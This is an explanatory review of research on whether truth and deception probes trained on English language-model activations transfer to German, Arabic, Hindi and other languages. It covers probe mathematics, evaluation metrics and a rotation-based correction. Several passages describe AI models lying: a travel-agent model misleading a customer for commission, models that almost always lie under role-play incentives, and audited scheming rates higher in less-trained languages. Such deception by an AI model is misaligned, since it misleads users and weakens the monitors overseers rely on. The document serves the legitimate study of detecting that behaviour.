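# Cross-lingual generalization of truthfulness and deception probes

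## What truth and deception probes are, and what it means to test them in another language

A truth probe is a small classifier that predicts whether a sentence is true or false from the numbers a language model computes internally while processing it. A deception probe is built the same way but predicts whether a response the model has produced is a lie. Both are attractive because a model can output a falsehood while its internal state carries the information that it is false, and someone who sees only the text has no access to that information. Researchers have trained and tested nearly all of these probes on English. Models answer in many languages, so it matters whether a probe trained on English sentences still works when the model is processing German or Hindi ones.

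### From a sentence to a vector

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each one a vector, a long list of numbers. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Each layer updates every vector by adding to it, and a mechanism called attention lets the update use information from earlier tokens. An activation is the vector for one token after one layer. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) worked mainly with LLaMA3-8B, where each activation is a list of 4,096 numbers.

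One of their test statements is "The city of Bhopal is in India", which becomes "Die Stadt Bhopal liegt in Indien" following the pattern of their German translations. Both sentences are true and mean the same thing, but they share hardly any words apart from the city's name. The model computes separate activations for each sentence, and nothing in its architecture forces those activations to be similar.

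A seven-word sentence gives at least seven activations per layer, and a probe normally uses only one. This is usually the activation at the last token, because each token can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so no earlier position has access to the whole sentence. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, also had experimental evidence for this choice. They ran LLaMA-13B on a prompt that ended in a claim about a Spanish word, once with a true claim and once with a false one. Then they copied single activations from one run into the other and measured how far each copy moved the model towards answering TRUE or FALSE. One influential group of activations was at the token that ends the clause, in layers 7 to 13. They hypothesised that the model computes and stores the claim's truth value there, and they took the activations for their probes from layer 13.

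Bürger and colleagues chose the layer where true and false statements lie farthest apart relative to the spread within each group, which is layer 12 for LLaMA3-8B. Both choices are based on English text, so the best layer for German could be different.

### Fitting the probe

Training starts from a list of labelled statements. Each goes through the model on its own, and the researcher stores one vector $x_i$ for it along with a label $y_i$, 1 for true and 0 for false. After that the language model has no further part in the training, and the remaining job is to find a rule that separates two clouds of points. In logistic regression the rule is

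$$p(\text{true}\mid x)=\sigma(w^\top x+b),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Here $w$ holds one weight for each number in the activation, $b$ is a constant called the bias, and $\sigma$ squeezes any score into the range from 0 to 1. Writing $p_i$ for the prediction on statement $i$, fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to make

$$-\sum_i \big[\,y_i\log p_i+(1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

as small as possible, which penalises confident wrong predictions most heavily. The vector $w$ is a direction in activation space, and $w^\top x$ measures how far along that direction a statement lies.

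The other common method needs no optimisation at all. Average the vectors of the true statements, average those of the false ones, and subtract:

$$\theta=\mu^+-\mu^-$$

Marks and Tegmark call this mass-mean probing. They centre the data so that its average is zero, and score a new statement with $\sigma(\theta^\top x)$. Adding a constant $b$ makes the cut-off adjustable, and the formula becomes $\sigma(\theta^\top x+b)$.

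Their argument for the simpler method applies when the activations also encode another feature whose direction is not perpendicular to the direction for truth. Logistic regression then tilts $w$ to cancel the interference. This helps on sentences like the training ones, but $w$ no longer points along truth itself. The difference of means still points along truth so long as the other feature varies independently of truth. In their tests across English datasets, mass-mean probes did generalise better on average, though only slightly. The argument has some bearing on translation, since a correction fitted to the quirks of English could easily be wrong for German.

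A probe, like any trained classifier, might create the pattern it appears to detect. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, tested for this by giving Llama-3.1-8B random weights and training four kinds of probe on its activations for statements about animals. The probes scored between 0.50 and 0.58, where 0.5 is guessing. With the model's real weights, all four scored 1.0, so at least in this case the structure comes from the model's training rather than from the probes.

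### Where truth probing began

Most later work builds on two papers from 2023. In *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, Azaria and Mitchell (2023) assembled 6,084 English sentences on six topics, from cities to chemical elements. They trained a classifier on five topics at a time and tested it on the sixth. The classifier was a small neural network with three hidden layers, so it was not a linear probe. At the best layer, it labelled 71% of sentences correctly using activations from OPT-6.7b and 83% using LLaMA2-7b. The same classifier reached 54% using sentence vectors from BERT, an older language model. The labels record whether a sentence is true, not whether anyone is lying, despite the paper's title. Azaria and Mitchell acknowledged that they had tested only English. They expected a classifier trained in one language to work on statements in another, but left the test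 for future work.

Marks and Tegmark moved to linear probes and to simpler, less ambiguous statements. Probes that they trained only on comparisons of numbers ("Fifty-one is larger than sixty-seven") reached at least 92% accuracy on statements such as "The Spanish word 'uno' means 'one'". This is transfer between topics rather than languages, because the test items are English sentences that mention a Spanish word. The transfer does seem to be real, judging by *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which repeated the exercise with a baseline classifier that uses only short word sequences, not activations. On the Spanish-word statements, this baseline scored 0.49, while the published probes scored 0.97 on two Llama-2 models.

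Later work found that not every model has a consistent truth direction, meaning one direction that separates true from false whatever the form of the sentence. Bao and colleagues trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on negated ones. The probes beat chance on all six topics for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct but on none of them for Llama-2-7B.

### True statements, correct answers and lies

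A probe's label can record whether a statement is true, whether the model's own answer is correct, or whether the model is lying. Papers often conflate these, and "truthfulness" can refer to any of them.

To train a probe for the truth of statements, a researcher writes true and false sentences and labels them by looking up the facts. The model only has to process the sentences. A sound translation keeps the original's label, so the German version of "Bhopal is in India" is also labeled true. Marks and Tegmark studied only this kind of truth, excluding answers to questions, deceptive expressions of opinion, and what they call compliance, where a prompt asks for a wrong answer and the model supplies one. They acknowledged that with such simple statements they could not distinguish "true" from "widely believed".

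Correctness labels record whether a model's own output is right. Someone asks the model which country Bhopal is in, for example, and a grader compares its answer with a reference. Azaria and Mitchell did this on a small scale, with three people fact-checking 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had generated. These labels apply only to the model that produced the output. They also can't be reused across languages, because a model may answer correctly in English and wrongly in German, so a researcher who copied the English grades to the German answers would be training or testing on wrong labels. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026) measures how many of the claims a model judges correctly in English it still judges correctly after translation.

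A false statement is a lie only if it contradicts what the model believes. Suppose a model answers "India" when asked plainly which country Bhopal is in, but tells a customer it is in Nepal when playing a travel agent who stands to earn a commission. The second answer is a lie because it contradicts the first. If the model had said Nepal both times, it would simply be wrong. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) defines lying as making a statement $S$ that differs from the model's belief $B$, with the intent that the receiver accept $S$ as true. It defines a belief as the answer the model gives without pressure, provided that the answer stays consistent across related questions. Every item therefore needs a prompt that creates an incentive to lie and a separate set of neutral questions. The researchers asked the neutral question three times and, for yes-or-no propositions,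 added two indirect ones. A second language model then extracted what each response claimed. Its results matched the researchers' own hand labels on 86.4% of a validation sample, so even in English some of the lie labels are wrong.

Under this definition, a true sentence can be a lie. For example, a model lies if it wrongly represents Bhopal as being in Nepal and tells the customer "India" in order to mislead. Truth labels and lie labels can therefore disagree in both directions.

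Researchers often train probes on truth and then test them on lies. Bürger and colleagues trained on plain factual statements and tested on 26 role-play scenarios, each in a version with an incentive to lie and a version without. In one, an estate agent must sell a house with hidden termites. The model produced 208 replies, which the first author sorted by hand into 49 unambiguous lies, 55 unambiguous truthful replies and 104 doubtful ones. Their probe classified the clear cases with about 94% accuracy, but the model nearly always lied when it had the incentive, so a probe that detected the incentive would also have scored well. Only six honest replies under incentive were available to check this, and the probe classified 82% of them correctly on average over repeated training runs. Some researchers also question whether role-play counts as deception. Ren and colleagues excluded obviously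 fictional set-ups from their data because these may not trigger genuine deceit.

### What a test in a second language compares

The basic cross-lingual test applies the $w$ and $b$ fitted on English activations, unchanged, to the activations of German sentences. This is zero-shot transfer, which involves no retraining and no labels from the target language. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) uses this set-up, with safe and unsafe prompts in place of true and false statements.

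The result means little without two other scores. One is the English probe's score on unseen English sentences, which shows whether the probe works at all. The other is the score of a within-language probe, trained on German and tested on unseen German. *Fair Fact-Checking* fits and scores such probes separately for each language on translated claims.

In a hypothetical example, an English probe scores 0.95 on English and 0.78 on German. If a probe trained on German scores 0.80 on German, hardly any of the drop is due to poor transfer. Either the model makes less information about truth linearly available in German, or the German data is poor, and a better English probe would not help. If the German-trained probe scores 0.95, the information is available, but the English probe uses the wrong direction for German.

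A probe can fail even in the language it was trained on. *The Score Is Not the Structure* (2026) tests grammaticality probes in seventeen languages, and the within-language probes for Hindi, Urdu, Turkish and Arabic scored at or below chance. The amount of training data did not explain this. Probes trained on these languages had nothing to transfer, so a low score between one of them and another language would not have shown whether the two share structure. *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* (2026) handles this problem by requiring above-chance signal within each language before making any cross-lingual comparison.

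A probe's score on English can't replace the within-language score, which comes from training and testing a probe in the same language. *Does the Truthfulness Signal Survive Code-Mixing?* (2026) covers probes for hallucination (fabricated or wrong content) in English, Hindi and Hinglish, a mixture of the two. The best English probes scored between 0.77 and 0.84 on English, depending on the model, while Hindi and Hinglish probes scored 0.89 to 0.99 on their own languages. Using the English scores as the ceiling for Hindi and Hinglish would have set it far too low.

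### Accuracy and AUROC

Accuracy is the share of items the probe classifies correctly. It depends on a threshold, the score above which the probe returns "true" (or, for a deception probe, "lie"). AUROC needs no threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen true statement scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance, and 1.0 is perfect separation. A value near 0 means the probe ranks the statements almost perfectly in reverse, which happens with some directions on negated sentences.

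AUROC and accuracy can differ widely. In Bürger and colleagues' tests, true and false statements about cities separated perfectly along the probe's direction, with an AUROC of 1.0, yet the probe misclassified about 200 statements, all of them false. Its threshold, which came from other topics, was in the wrong place. Azaria and Mitchell had the same problem with sentences that OPT-6.7b generated. At one layer, their classifier had an AUROC of 0.76 but an accuracy of only 64%. When they used 30% of the sentences to pick a new threshold, accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

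Translation is a natural way to produce this kind of error. Suppose that every German activation equals its English counterpart plus some fixed vector $\delta$ that encodes "this is German". Each German score then shifts by the same amount:

$$w^\top(x+\delta)+b=(w^\top x+b)+w^\top\delta$$

The ranking of the German sentences doesn't change, so neither does the AUROC. But if $w^\top\delta$ is large enough, every German sentence falls on the same side of the threshold, and accuracy on a balanced test set drops to 50%. Two papers could therefore test the same probe on the same sentences and appear to contradict each other because one reports AUROC and the other accuracy. If a probe is meant to flag individual responses, its evaluation has to include the threshold.

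### How English the evidence is

The bias toward English extends across safety research as a whole. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were exclusively in English. *Taiwan Safety Benchmark and Breeze Guard* (2026) reports that another survey, of nearly 300 publications, found that even well-resourced languages other than English get minimal attention and that the gap is widening. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a systematic review, found that English dominates every category of study.

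Some evidence suggests that the behaviour a probe is meant to detect also varies by language. Truong, Panda and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Scheming Inversely Scales with Pretraining Language Coverage*, ran automated audits of the model Qwen3-30B-A3B in six languages and had another model score the transcripts from 1 to 10. Across five behaviours related to scheming, the average score was 34.2% higher in Spanish, Arabic, Portuguese and Vietnamese than in English and Chinese, the two languages they estimate make up most of the training data. This evidence is thin because it comes from one audited model and one judge model, and the differences in deception towards the user specifically are small, with English and Spanish both at 2.41. Still, if a model did deceive more in the languages it had seen less of, an English-only probe would be least tested in the languages where people needed it most.

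Most work on truth and deception probes in other languages is recent. Bürger and colleagues included a few hundred German translations in 2024. The Hinglish study and *Rift* date from the summer and autumn of 2026. *Rift* applies a probe trained on English lies to Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German.

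## How truth is arranged in a model's activations across languages

A probe trained on English can score badly on German sentences because its threshold is wrong, its direction is wrong, or the model doesn't represent the facts when it processes German. Accuracy alone doesn't distinguish these causes, but a simple model of the activations shows what to measure instead.

### A model of transfer

Suppose that the activation for a statement in language $L$ is

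$$x = m_L + y\,t_L + \varepsilon$$

Here $y$ is $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one. The language mean $m_L$ is the average activation over equal numbers of true and false statements in that language. The truth vector $t_L$ runs from this mean to the average for true statements, so it is half of the $\theta$ that Marks and Tegmark use in mass-mean probing. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and covers everything else about the statement, such as its topic and length.

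An English probe with weights $w$ and bias $b$ gives this statement the score

$$w^\top x+b = c_L + y\,a_L + w^\top\varepsilon,\qquad c_L=w^\top m_L+b,\qquad a_L=w^\top t_L$$

True statements score $c_L+a_L$ on average and false ones $c_L-a_L$. The midpoint between them is $c_L$, which is about zero for English because training puts the threshold there. If the noise in the scores follows a normal distribution with standard deviation $\sigma$, and half of the statements are true, then

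$$\text{accuracy}=\tfrac12\left[\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_L+c_L}{\sigma}\right)+\Phi\!\left(\frac{a_L-c_L}{\sigma}\right)\right],\qquad \text{AUROC}=\Phi\!\left(\frac{\sqrt2\,a_L}{\sigma}\right)$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$.

### The failures in numbers

Suppose a probe gives true English statements an average score of $+1$ and false ones $-1$, with a standard deviation of 0.5 in each group. With a threshold of 0, it classifies 97.7% of English statements correctly, and its AUROC is 0.998.

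Suppose the German mean differs by a fixed vector, like the earlier $\delta$, that adds 1.5 to every score. True statements then average 2.5 and false ones 0.5. The probe still gets nearly every true statement right, but it also calls 84% of the false ones true, so accuracy falls to about 58%. The AUROC stays at 0.998. This is a threshold error, and researchers have seen it in Urdu with probes that detect wrong answers. In a deception probe, a shift towards "lie" would cause a high false positive rate.

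A direction error occurs when the German truth vector has the same length as the English one but points in a different direction. If $w$ lies along the English truth vector and the noise is equally large in every direction, a rotation by an angle $\varphi$ multiplies $a_L$ by $\cos\varphi$. At 60 degrees the averages move to $+0.5$ and $-0.5$, accuracy is 84% and AUROC is 0.92. At 90 degrees the English probe does no better than chance. Beyond 90 degrees it tends to rank false statements above true ones, and at 120 degrees the AUROC is 0.08.

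If the model doesn't encode the facts in German at all, $t_L$ is zero and every linear probe performs at chance, even one trained on German. A partial loss is probably more common. If the German truth vector keeps its direction but is half as long, the English probe gets 84% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.92, the same as after the 60-degree rotation.

| Change between English and German | English probe, accuracy | English probe, AUROC | German-trained probe, AUROC |
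|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.7% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Mean moves every score by +1.5 | 58% | 0.998 | 0.998 |
| Truth vector rotates by 60° | 84% | 0.92 | 0.998 |
| Truth vector halves in length | 84% | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| Truth vector vanishes | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 |

### Which comparison finds which failure

A formula makes the earlier comparison with a within-language probe exact. Write $A_{\text{en}\to L}$ for the AUROC of an English probe on language $L$, and so on. The total loss splits into two parts:

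$$A_{\text{en}\to\text{en}}-A_{\text{en}\to L}=\big(A_{\text{en}\to\text{en}}-A_{L\to L}\big)+\big(A_{L\to L}-A_{\text{en}\to L}\big)$$

The left-hand bracket is the information that no linear probe can recover in language $L$, even with enough good data, and the right-hand bracket is what is lost by using the English direction.

Neither bracket contains the threshold error. A researcher can measure this error by choosing a new threshold on labelled target-language sentences, as Azaria and Mitchell did for generated sentences, and seeing how much accuracy improves. Without labels, the researcher can instead estimate the two language means and shift the target-language activations by the difference. This works only if both samples contain similar proportions of true statements. In the example above, if 80% of the German sample were true and the English sample were balanced, the estimated German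 mean would include 0.6 times the truth vector. Subtracting it would cut accuracy on a balanced test from 97.7% to about 89%, even if the two languages already had identical means.

The angle between two languages' truth vectors is not very informative by itself. According to an appendix to *Fair Fact-Checking*, an earlier version of the paper attributed wrong answers outside English to the truth direction being nearly perpendicular to the direction that the model's output layer uses. But the measured angle was close to 90 degrees in every language, including English. The cosine between two unrelated directions in a space of $d$ dimensions varies around zero with a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$, or 0.016 when $d$ is 4,096, so an angle near 90 degrees is expected by default.

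How well a probe separates true from false statements depends on the distance between their averages along the probe's direction, divided by the spread along that direction. Real activations vary a lot in some directions and very little in others, so a probe at 87 degrees to the truth vector can still separate the classes well if there is little noise along its direction. The worked example simplifies by assuming equal noise in every direction, which makes angles look more informative than they are.

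### Language is easy to read, so the means differ

A linear classifier can separate two languages almost perfectly only if their average activations differ along some direction. Kim and Lee (2025), in *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs*, trained linear classifiers on all 268 layers of six models. The classifiers used the activation at a sentence's last token to predict whether the sentence was English, Spanish, French, German or Chinese, with 5,000 training and 2,500 validation sentences per language.

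Before the first layer, accuracy at identifying the language was close to the 20% expected from guessing. This makes sense because the last token's vector has not yet received anything from the rest of the sentence. After one layer, accuracy was between 93% and 99.8%, depending on the model. Accuracy averaged over layers ranged from 85.5% to 96.2% across the six models. The paper's introduction gives an average of 99.8%, which its table of results doesn't support. The weakest case is Chinese in GPT-OSS-20B, where accuracy fell to 59% in the last layer, still far above chance.

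Newer results with ten languages are stronger. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), linear probes on the full activation identified the language with at least 96% accuracy at every layer of every model. In the middle layers of the Qwen3 models, SmolLM3 and all but the smallest BLOOM model, the directions that hold 98% of the variance carry almost no information about language, but the language can be identified from the remaining 2% with at least 99% accuracy. A logistic-regression probe for truth can put large weights on such low-variance directions, so even a small difference between languages there could change its scores.

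An English truth probe may not have a threshold error in another language, because only the part of the language difference that lies along $w$ affects the score. In 4,096 dimensions, a language offset in a random direction would have to be about 96 times as long as the truth vector to add 1.5 to the scores in the worked example. Whether real offsets line up with probe directions has to be measured.

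Xiao, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing LLMs' Knowledge Boundary Cognition Across Languages*, have the best evidence on how truth is arranged across languages, though for a neighbouring concept. Most of their probes distinguish questions with a false premise, such as "When did Google release ChatGPT?", from questions with a true one, such as "When did OpenAI release ChatGPT?" They trained a linear probe in one language and tested it on others without retraining, then repeated the test after adding the difference between the two languages' mean activations to every target-language activation. In a run with English, Thai and Chinese, this raised average accuracy from 53.1% to 75.6% at layer 4 and from 66.3% to 78.9% at layer 5, but only from 86.0% to 86.5% at layer 18.

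Differences in mean activations between languages therefore hurt probes a lot in early layers but little in later ones, where probes work best. Correcting for these differences doesn't require translations of the same questions. When Xiao and colleagues instead estimated each language's mean from about 7,000 unrelated questions, the correction worked about as well at layer 18 and slightly less well at layers 4 and 5.

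*The Geometry of Multilingual Language Model Representations* (2022) describes a similar layout in an earlier generation of multilingual models, with each language in its own region of activation space. Projecting one language's activations onto another language's region made a model's predictions much worse. In the middle layers, though, the regions had similar shapes once each language's mean activation was subtracted.

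### How far the direction turns

In Xiao and colleagues' tests, mean-shifting left a gap between transferred and within-language probes. They then used a few hundred translated question pairs to fit an unrestricted linear map from the target language's activations to the source language's, which nearly closed the gap. This is consistent with a change of direction as well as mean, but doesn't establish one, because an unrestricted map can also stretch some directions and delete others, and deleting irrelevant directions could alone help a probe. Something like this seems to have happened with Khmer, where trained probes did better on mapped activations from other languages than on Khmer itself.

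The results also depend on the direction of transfer. An English probe that scored 89% on English scored 79% on Khmer, even at the layer where transfer worked best. Khmer was the hardest target for every source language, yet probes trained on Khmer transferred to the others with fairly consistent accuracy. Rotation can't explain this asymmetry, since the angle between English and Khmer is the same both ways. In the model above, the signal is $|t_{\text{km}}|\cos\varphi$ from English to Khmer and $|t_{\text{en}}|\cos\varphi$ from Khmer to English. If the noise is comparable and the threshold isn't the cause, the asymmetry suggests that the truth vector is shorter in Khmer, meaning that the model encodes truth less strongly in that language.

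Studies have measured rotation directly for other concepts. In *Do Multilingual LLMs Think In English?* (2025), vectors for the same topic had a cosine of about 0.8 across languages in four large models, an angle of about 37 degrees. For sentiment, *Steering with Multilingual Lexicons for Sentiment Control in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports cosines from 0.94 (Javanese in Qwen-3) to 0.997. The sentiment figures compare each language's direction with one pooled over all the languages, which makes the languages look more similar than they are. If five languages were equally similar to one another and each had a cosine of 0.94 with their average, any two would have a cosine of only about 0.85.

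In the worked example, a cosine of 0.8 would leave the English probe with 94.5% accuracy and an AUROC of 0.988, a modest loss. If truth vectors rotate no more between languages than topic vectors do, direction errors should be mild. Negation also seems to transfer well, which matters because some truth directions reverse on negated sentences. *"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) found that probes that tell affirmative from negated sentences transferred with high accuracy between most pairs of four languages.

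Directions related to truth can differ much more than this even within English. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) trained a probe for correct answers on TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, and tested it on HaluEval, another English dataset. The probe's AUROC there was between 0.18 and 0.47, depending on the model. A probe refitted on HaluEval reached 0.99, and the absolute cosine between the two directions was 0.08. The activations therefore contained information about which HaluEval answers were correct, but the original probe used the wrong direction to read it. If changing the question format can do this, a cross-lingual test that changes both format and language won't reveal much about the effect of language.

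A single direction may separate true from false statements in every language even if English data alone isn't enough to find it. Xiao and colleagues pooled true and false statements in eight languages and used the labels from all eight to find the directions that best separate them at layer 19 of Qwen2.5-7B. In their plot, one nearly flat boundary separates true from false statements across all languages and topics. But suppose the English and German truth vectors are 60 degrees apart, and a probe trained on both languages points halfway between them. That probe would be 30 degrees from each vector and would classify 95.8% of statements correctly in both languages, while a probe trained only on English would classify 84% correctly in German. The plot could therefore look the same even if probes trained only on English transferred quite poorly.

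### The layer matters

All of these quantities vary with depth. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, transfer was worst near the input, best in the middle layers of Llama models and somewhat later in Qwen models, and worse again in the final layers. Transfer also depended on the choice of token. With the last token, average accuracy was 86.8% within a language and 84.0% across languages. Averaging over all tokens barely changed within-language accuracy but lowered cross-language accuracy to 79.5%.

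Wang, Adel and colleagues (2025), in *Lost in Multilinguality*, found a matching pattern in how models recall facts. They gave LLaMA2-7B and BLOOM-560M the same questions in several languages ("What is the capital of Canada? The answer is:") and compared the last-token activations. The average cosine similarity between the activations for English and those for the other languages rose to about 0.8 in the middle layers, then fell in the final layers, starting at layer 28 in LLaMA2 and layer 19 in BLOOM.

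All prompts ended with the same phrase and a colon, which alone could have made their activations similar. Wang and colleagues checked this by also comparing questions about different facts. From layer 12 of LLaMA2, activations for different facts became less similar, while those for translations of the same fact stayed highly similar, so the overlap reflects the content of the question. They conclude that the model computes the answer in a space that the languages largely share, and converts it to the target language only in the last layers. This conversion sometimes fails, as when the model reaches "Ottawa" internally but answers "Toronto" in Chinese.

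A high cosine similarity between whole activations doesn't guarantee that the truth vectors match, since truth is a small part of what an activation encodes. But it is a good reason to test transfer at several layers, not just the one that works best for English.

### Facts that the model encodes but does not report

When a model gives worse answers in Arabic than in English, it may lack the facts in Arabic or fail to turn them into the right answer. *Fair Fact-Checking* tries to measure how much each problem contributes. The researchers gave eight instruction-tuned models, with 3 to 70 billion parameters, 1,500 claims in English, Portuguese, Polish, German, Arabic, Chinese, Russian and Turkish, half of them true. The abstract describes the claims as a mix of fact-checked news and encyclopedic facts, but the appendix assigns all 1,500 to 18 fill-in templates such as "S and O are twin cities".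 Twin cities, shared borders and official languages account for nearly three quarters of the claims, so the results are mostly about geography. Some of the wording is also poor, such as Polish claims that leave nouns in their dictionary form where the grammar requires another case.

The researchers asked the model, in the language of each claim, whether the claim was true or false. They measured its answer as the score for TRUE as the next token minus the score for FALSE. They also trained a separate logistic-regression probe for each language on the activations at the end of the prompt, using 750 claims for training and the other 750 for testing. They report results from the best layer they tried. If they chose that layer using the test claims, as the description seems to imply, the probe scores are slightly inflated.

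The most striking case is Arabic in Llama-3B. The model's verdicts have an AUROC of 0.523, so it is practically guessing. A probe trained on Arabic gets 0.871 from the same model's activations. On average over all models, the results were:

| | English | Other seven languages |
|---|---|---|
| Model's own verdict, AUROC | 0.870 | 0.823 |
| Within-language probe, AUROC | 0.935 | 0.910 |
| Lost between probe and verdict | 0.066 | 0.086 |

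The models' verdicts are 0.046 worse outside English. Probe scores are also 0.026 worse, and the researchers attribute this part of the drop to weaker encoding. The other 0.021 is extra loss between probe and verdict (the parts don't add up exactly because of rounding). Even in English, the models' verdicts are well short of what a probe can extract.

The average drop of 0.026 in probe scores outside English is a mild case of missing information, one of the three failures. The drop varies widely between models and is only 0.004 for Qwen-32B but 0.070 for Mistral-7B.

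The 0.021 is harder to interpret because the models had to answer with the English words TRUE and FALSE regardless of the prompt's language. Some of the extra loss could come from switching languages, and a test with Arabic answer words might show a smaller extra loss.

A technical fault can also look like missing knowledge. The researchers first ran DeepSeek-67B with a tokeniser, the component that splits text into tokens, that silently dropped all non-Latin script, so every Arabic, Chinese and Russian prompt reached the model empty. The model's Chinese verdicts had an AUROC of 0.501, which rose to 0.855 with a working tokeniser. Before running a model, the researchers now convert every prompt to tokens and back and compare the result with the original. Anyone who finds a probe at chance in a new script should do the same before concluding that the model doesn't know the facts.

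Scores based only on a model's outputs can't show whether the model fails to encode a statement's truth or encodes it without reporting it. *Truth in Contrast* (Srey, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) scored translated true and false statements by how much more probability the model assigns to a statement when the context describes it as factual than when the context describes it as non-factual. The AUROC was 0.78 in English, about 0.7 in five other European languages, 0.58 in Hindi and 0.60 in Thai. None of the ten methods the paper compared exceeded 0.65 in Hindi or Thai. The models may encode little about these statements in Hindi and Thai, or they may encode more than their outputs show, as Llama-3B did in Arabic, where its verdicts were worse than these scores but its activations held plenty of information about truth.

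*Fair Fact-Checking* never applies an English probe to another language. Its within-language scores show that truth is linearly encoded in all eight languages, but the scores would be the same if each language used a completely different direction.

### Undoing the shift and the rotation

The researchers' proposed repair, which they call RoSh, treats the difference between languages as a shift plus a rotation and reverses both while the model is running. With activations written as rows, it replaces the activation $h$ of a claim in language $L$ with

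$$h' = (h-\mu_L)\,R+\mu_{\text{en}}$$

where $\mu_L$ and $\mu_{\text{en}}$ are the average activations over the same claims in the two languages and $R$ is a rotation matrix.

In a small example from the paper, the model's answer depends only on the first coordinate of the activation. In English, the true claims sit at $(2,1)$ and $(2,-1)$ and the false ones at $(-2,1)$ and $(-2,-1)$, so the model answers perfectly. In Arabic, the true claims sit at $(4,7)$ and $(6,7)$ and the false ones at $(4,3)$ and $(6,3)$. True and false are still clearly separated, but along the second coordinate, which doesn't affect the answer. Subtracting the Arabic mean $(5,5)$ moves $(4,7)$ to $(-1,2)$, and a clockwise quarter turn moves that to $(2,1)$, its English counterpart. Shifting alone would not help, because true and false would still be separated along the second coordinate.

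To find $R$, the researchers stack the centred activations of the 750 training claims into a matrix $A$ for language $L$ and a matrix $B$ for English, with translations in matching rows. They then look for the rotation that brings $A$ closest to $B$:

$$R=\underset{R^\top R=I}{\arg\min}\;\lVert AR-B\rVert_F$$

This is the orthogonal Procrustes problem. The subscript $F$ marks the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. A rotation doesn't change lengths, so bringing $AR$ close to $B$ amounts to maximising their overlap, $\operatorname{tr}(R^\top A^\top B)$. The solution follows from a standard factorisation, the singular value decomposition:

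$$A^\top B=U\Sigma V^\top,\qquad R=UV^\top$$

The columns of $U$ and $V$ are paired directions, one from each language, ordered by how strongly the activations vary together along them. $R$ turns each direction in $U$ onto its partner in $V$. (The constraint also allows reflections, and some of the fitted matrices include one.)

The researchers fit the rotation using translated claims, without truth labels. They do use labels to choose where to apply it, picking the three layers per language where it improves AUROC most on the training claims. At those layers, they rotate only the activation at the position where the model is about to answer.

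On the held-out claims, the average AUROC of non-English verdicts rose from 0.823 to 0.859. Averaged over models, this closed 75% of the gap to English, counting as 100% the two models whose non-English verdicts overtook their English ones. The AUROC improved in 51 of the 56 combinations of model and language. For Arabic, Llama-3B's verdicts rose from 0.523 to 0.841, close to the probe's AUROC, while DeepSeek-67B's rose only from 0.642 to 0.658.

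### What the controls support

Shifts and rotations are reversible, so the correction can't add or remove information about the claim. If the verdicts improve, the later layers must be making better use of information that was already there. This is a good argument, and the controls mostly support it. The controls come from a run with slightly different averages, 0.820 without correction and 0.853 with the full method.

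| Control | AUROC outside English |
|---|---|
| No correction | 0.820 |
| Full method | 0.853 |
| Rotation only | 0.844 |
| Shift only | 0.834 |
| Shift of the same size in a random direction | 0.819 |
| Correct map at the wrong layer | 0.793 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.786 |
| Random rotation | 0.658 |
| Rotation fitted to wrongly paired claims | 0.621 |

The last two rows aren't very informative, because a random rotation in the middle of a network wrecks the model's computation, so almost any sensible correction would beat it. Comparing the real shift with a random one of equal size is more useful, because the random shift has almost no effect. The real shift alone recovers 43% of the full gain, and the rotation alone recovers 74%. A shift would not change the AUROC of a linear probe at the same layer, but it helps here because the corrected activation then passes through further,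 nonlinear layers.

The unrestricted map did worse than no correction, although Xiao and colleagues' similar map worked well. One likely reason is that they passed the map's output straight to a linear probe, which is insensitive to distortion in directions it doesn't use, while in *Fair Fact-Checking* the output had to pass through the rest of the model. With only 750 claims and thousands of dimensions, an unrestricted map also rescales directions with little data, which a rotation can't do.

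A fitted rotation doesn't measure how far two languages' activations are turned from each other, even when it aligns them well, because with 750 claims and at least 3,072 dimensions, infinitely many rotations fit equally well. In Llama-3B, the rotations the researchers used were nearly as far from the identity matrix as a random rotation would be (76.5 against 78.4, by the Frobenius norm). Switching to the equally good solution closest to the identity halved the distance to 38.7 and changed the AUROC by less than 0.001, so about half of the original distance was arbitrary. The rotation also aligns everything the activations encode about the claims, not only their truth.

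The model's output layer is linear and scores TRUE against FALSE along the same direction in every language, much as an English probe would. Aligning Arabic activations with English ones improves the model's answers in Arabic, and it seems plausible that the same alignment would help an English truth probe. The researchers could test this with little extra work, because they already have matched activations in eight languages and a rotation for each. They would train a probe on the English activations and score it on the Arabic ones, with and without the rotation.

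## Tests on translated true and false statements

Bürger and colleagues trained truth probes only on English statements and then applied them to German translations. This was one of several tests of a broader claim that a model separates true from false statements along one direction, whatever the form of the sentence. Negated sentences were the known counterexample. Bürger and colleagues' explanation of why probes fail on negation is also useful for thinking about transfer between languages, because the two problems have the same mathematical form.

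### Two truth directions

A probe trained only on affirmative statements can do well on "The city of Bhopal is in India" and fail on "The city of Bhopal is not in India". Azaria and Mitchell's classifier fails in this way. To explain why, Bürger and colleagues approximate the activation of statement $j$ in dataset $i$ by

$$\hat a_{ij}=\mu_i+\tau_{ij}\,t_G+\tau_{ij}\,p_i\,t_P$$

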